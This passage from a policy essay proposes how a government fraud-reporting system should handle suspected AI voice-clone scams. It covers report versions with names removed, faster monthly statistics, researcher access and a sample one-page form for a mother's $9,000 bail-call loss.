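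Neither model can simply be copied, because fraud involves an adversary. Unlike a faulty valve, a scammer can rewrite his script after a safety warning. He can also file false reports to waste investigators' time or get a rival's account frozen. Identifying the product is also harder, since a patient usually knows which medicine she took, but the mother doesn't know which software produced what she heard.

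NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report because the lesson doesn't depend on it, but a bank can't return stolen money to an anonymous victim. A fraud system would therefore need two versions of each report. The bank and investigators would get the full version immediately, while analysts looking for new fraud methods would usually work from a copy without the victim's name.

### Faster figures, without a list of targets

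The ReportScams.gov Act would require an annual public report on the number and types of scams, the losses and the victims' demographics. The website would also have to update its information on recent trends at least every 90 days. Both would improve on the present system, but a new scam can spread widely within 90 days. Monthly counts by type of story would be more useful, and the FBI has published figures of this kind within seven weeks.

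None of these measures appears to give outside researchers access to the reports. The agencies have good reason to be cautious, because a collection of victims' names, phone numbers and losses would be very valuable to scammers. In the Aspen survey, 33% of adults had experienced fraud or a scam in the previous year, and roughly a third of them (10.6% of all adults) had experienced more than one.

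The bill could increase this danger, because the website would send the victim's name and contact details to every agency that received her report. It would also tell her which agencies might contact her, and a scammer who obtained that list could pose as one of them, much as scammers already impersonate IC3. The tracking number would offer some protection if she knew to ask callers for it, but not if scammers had stolen it along with her report.

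Removing names also isn't always enough to protect victims' privacy. The mother's story, county and exact loss might identify her to a neighbour. Agencies often hide very small numbers in public tables for this reason, but this can also hide new scams, which start with few reports. One solution would be to publish broad monthly counts and let approved researchers study the details on a secure government system, where they could search victims' reports without taking copies. They could use methods such as the proportional reporting ratio to look for changes in how scammers operate.

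### A minimal form for the $9,000 case

A form for reporting the bail call could fit on one page. Only the first two fields are urgent, so the mother should be able to submit those within minutes and add the rest later. The third column shows which gap each field would help close.

| Field | What the mother enters | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Did you send money, and have you called your bank? | Yes, at 1 p.m. today. Called the bank at 3:05 | Single intake: the site sends the report straight to IC3's recovery team |
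| Payment details | $9,000 by wire, with both banks, the recipient's name and the account number | Bank feed: analysts can link other victims to the account |
| What story did they tell? | A relative in trouble who needs bail | Faster publication: agencies can count the story even if nobody mentions AI |
| How did they contact you? | The caller's number, the time, and whether the voice answered questions | Single intake: every agency gets the same clues for linking cases |
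| Do you suspect AI? What did it do, and why do you think so? | Yes, it copied my son's voice. He was at work | Common AI field: records her suspicion as a suspicion |
| Do you have a recording or other file? | No | Route to the AI company: starts a search when a victim has a file |
| Official assessment of AI use | She leaves this blank | Common AI field: keeps evidence separate from her suspicion |
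| Tracking number | The site supplies it, and she gives it to her bank and the police | Single intake: agencies can avoid counting her loss twice |
| Your name and phone number, and may researchers use a copy without them? | Her details, and yes | Researcher access: keeps her identity out of the research copy |

The mother has no recording, so her case would start as "suspected" and might stay there. If police later arrested the caller and found samples of her son's voice on the caller's laptop, an investigator could change the assessment to "supported" without altering what she wrote.
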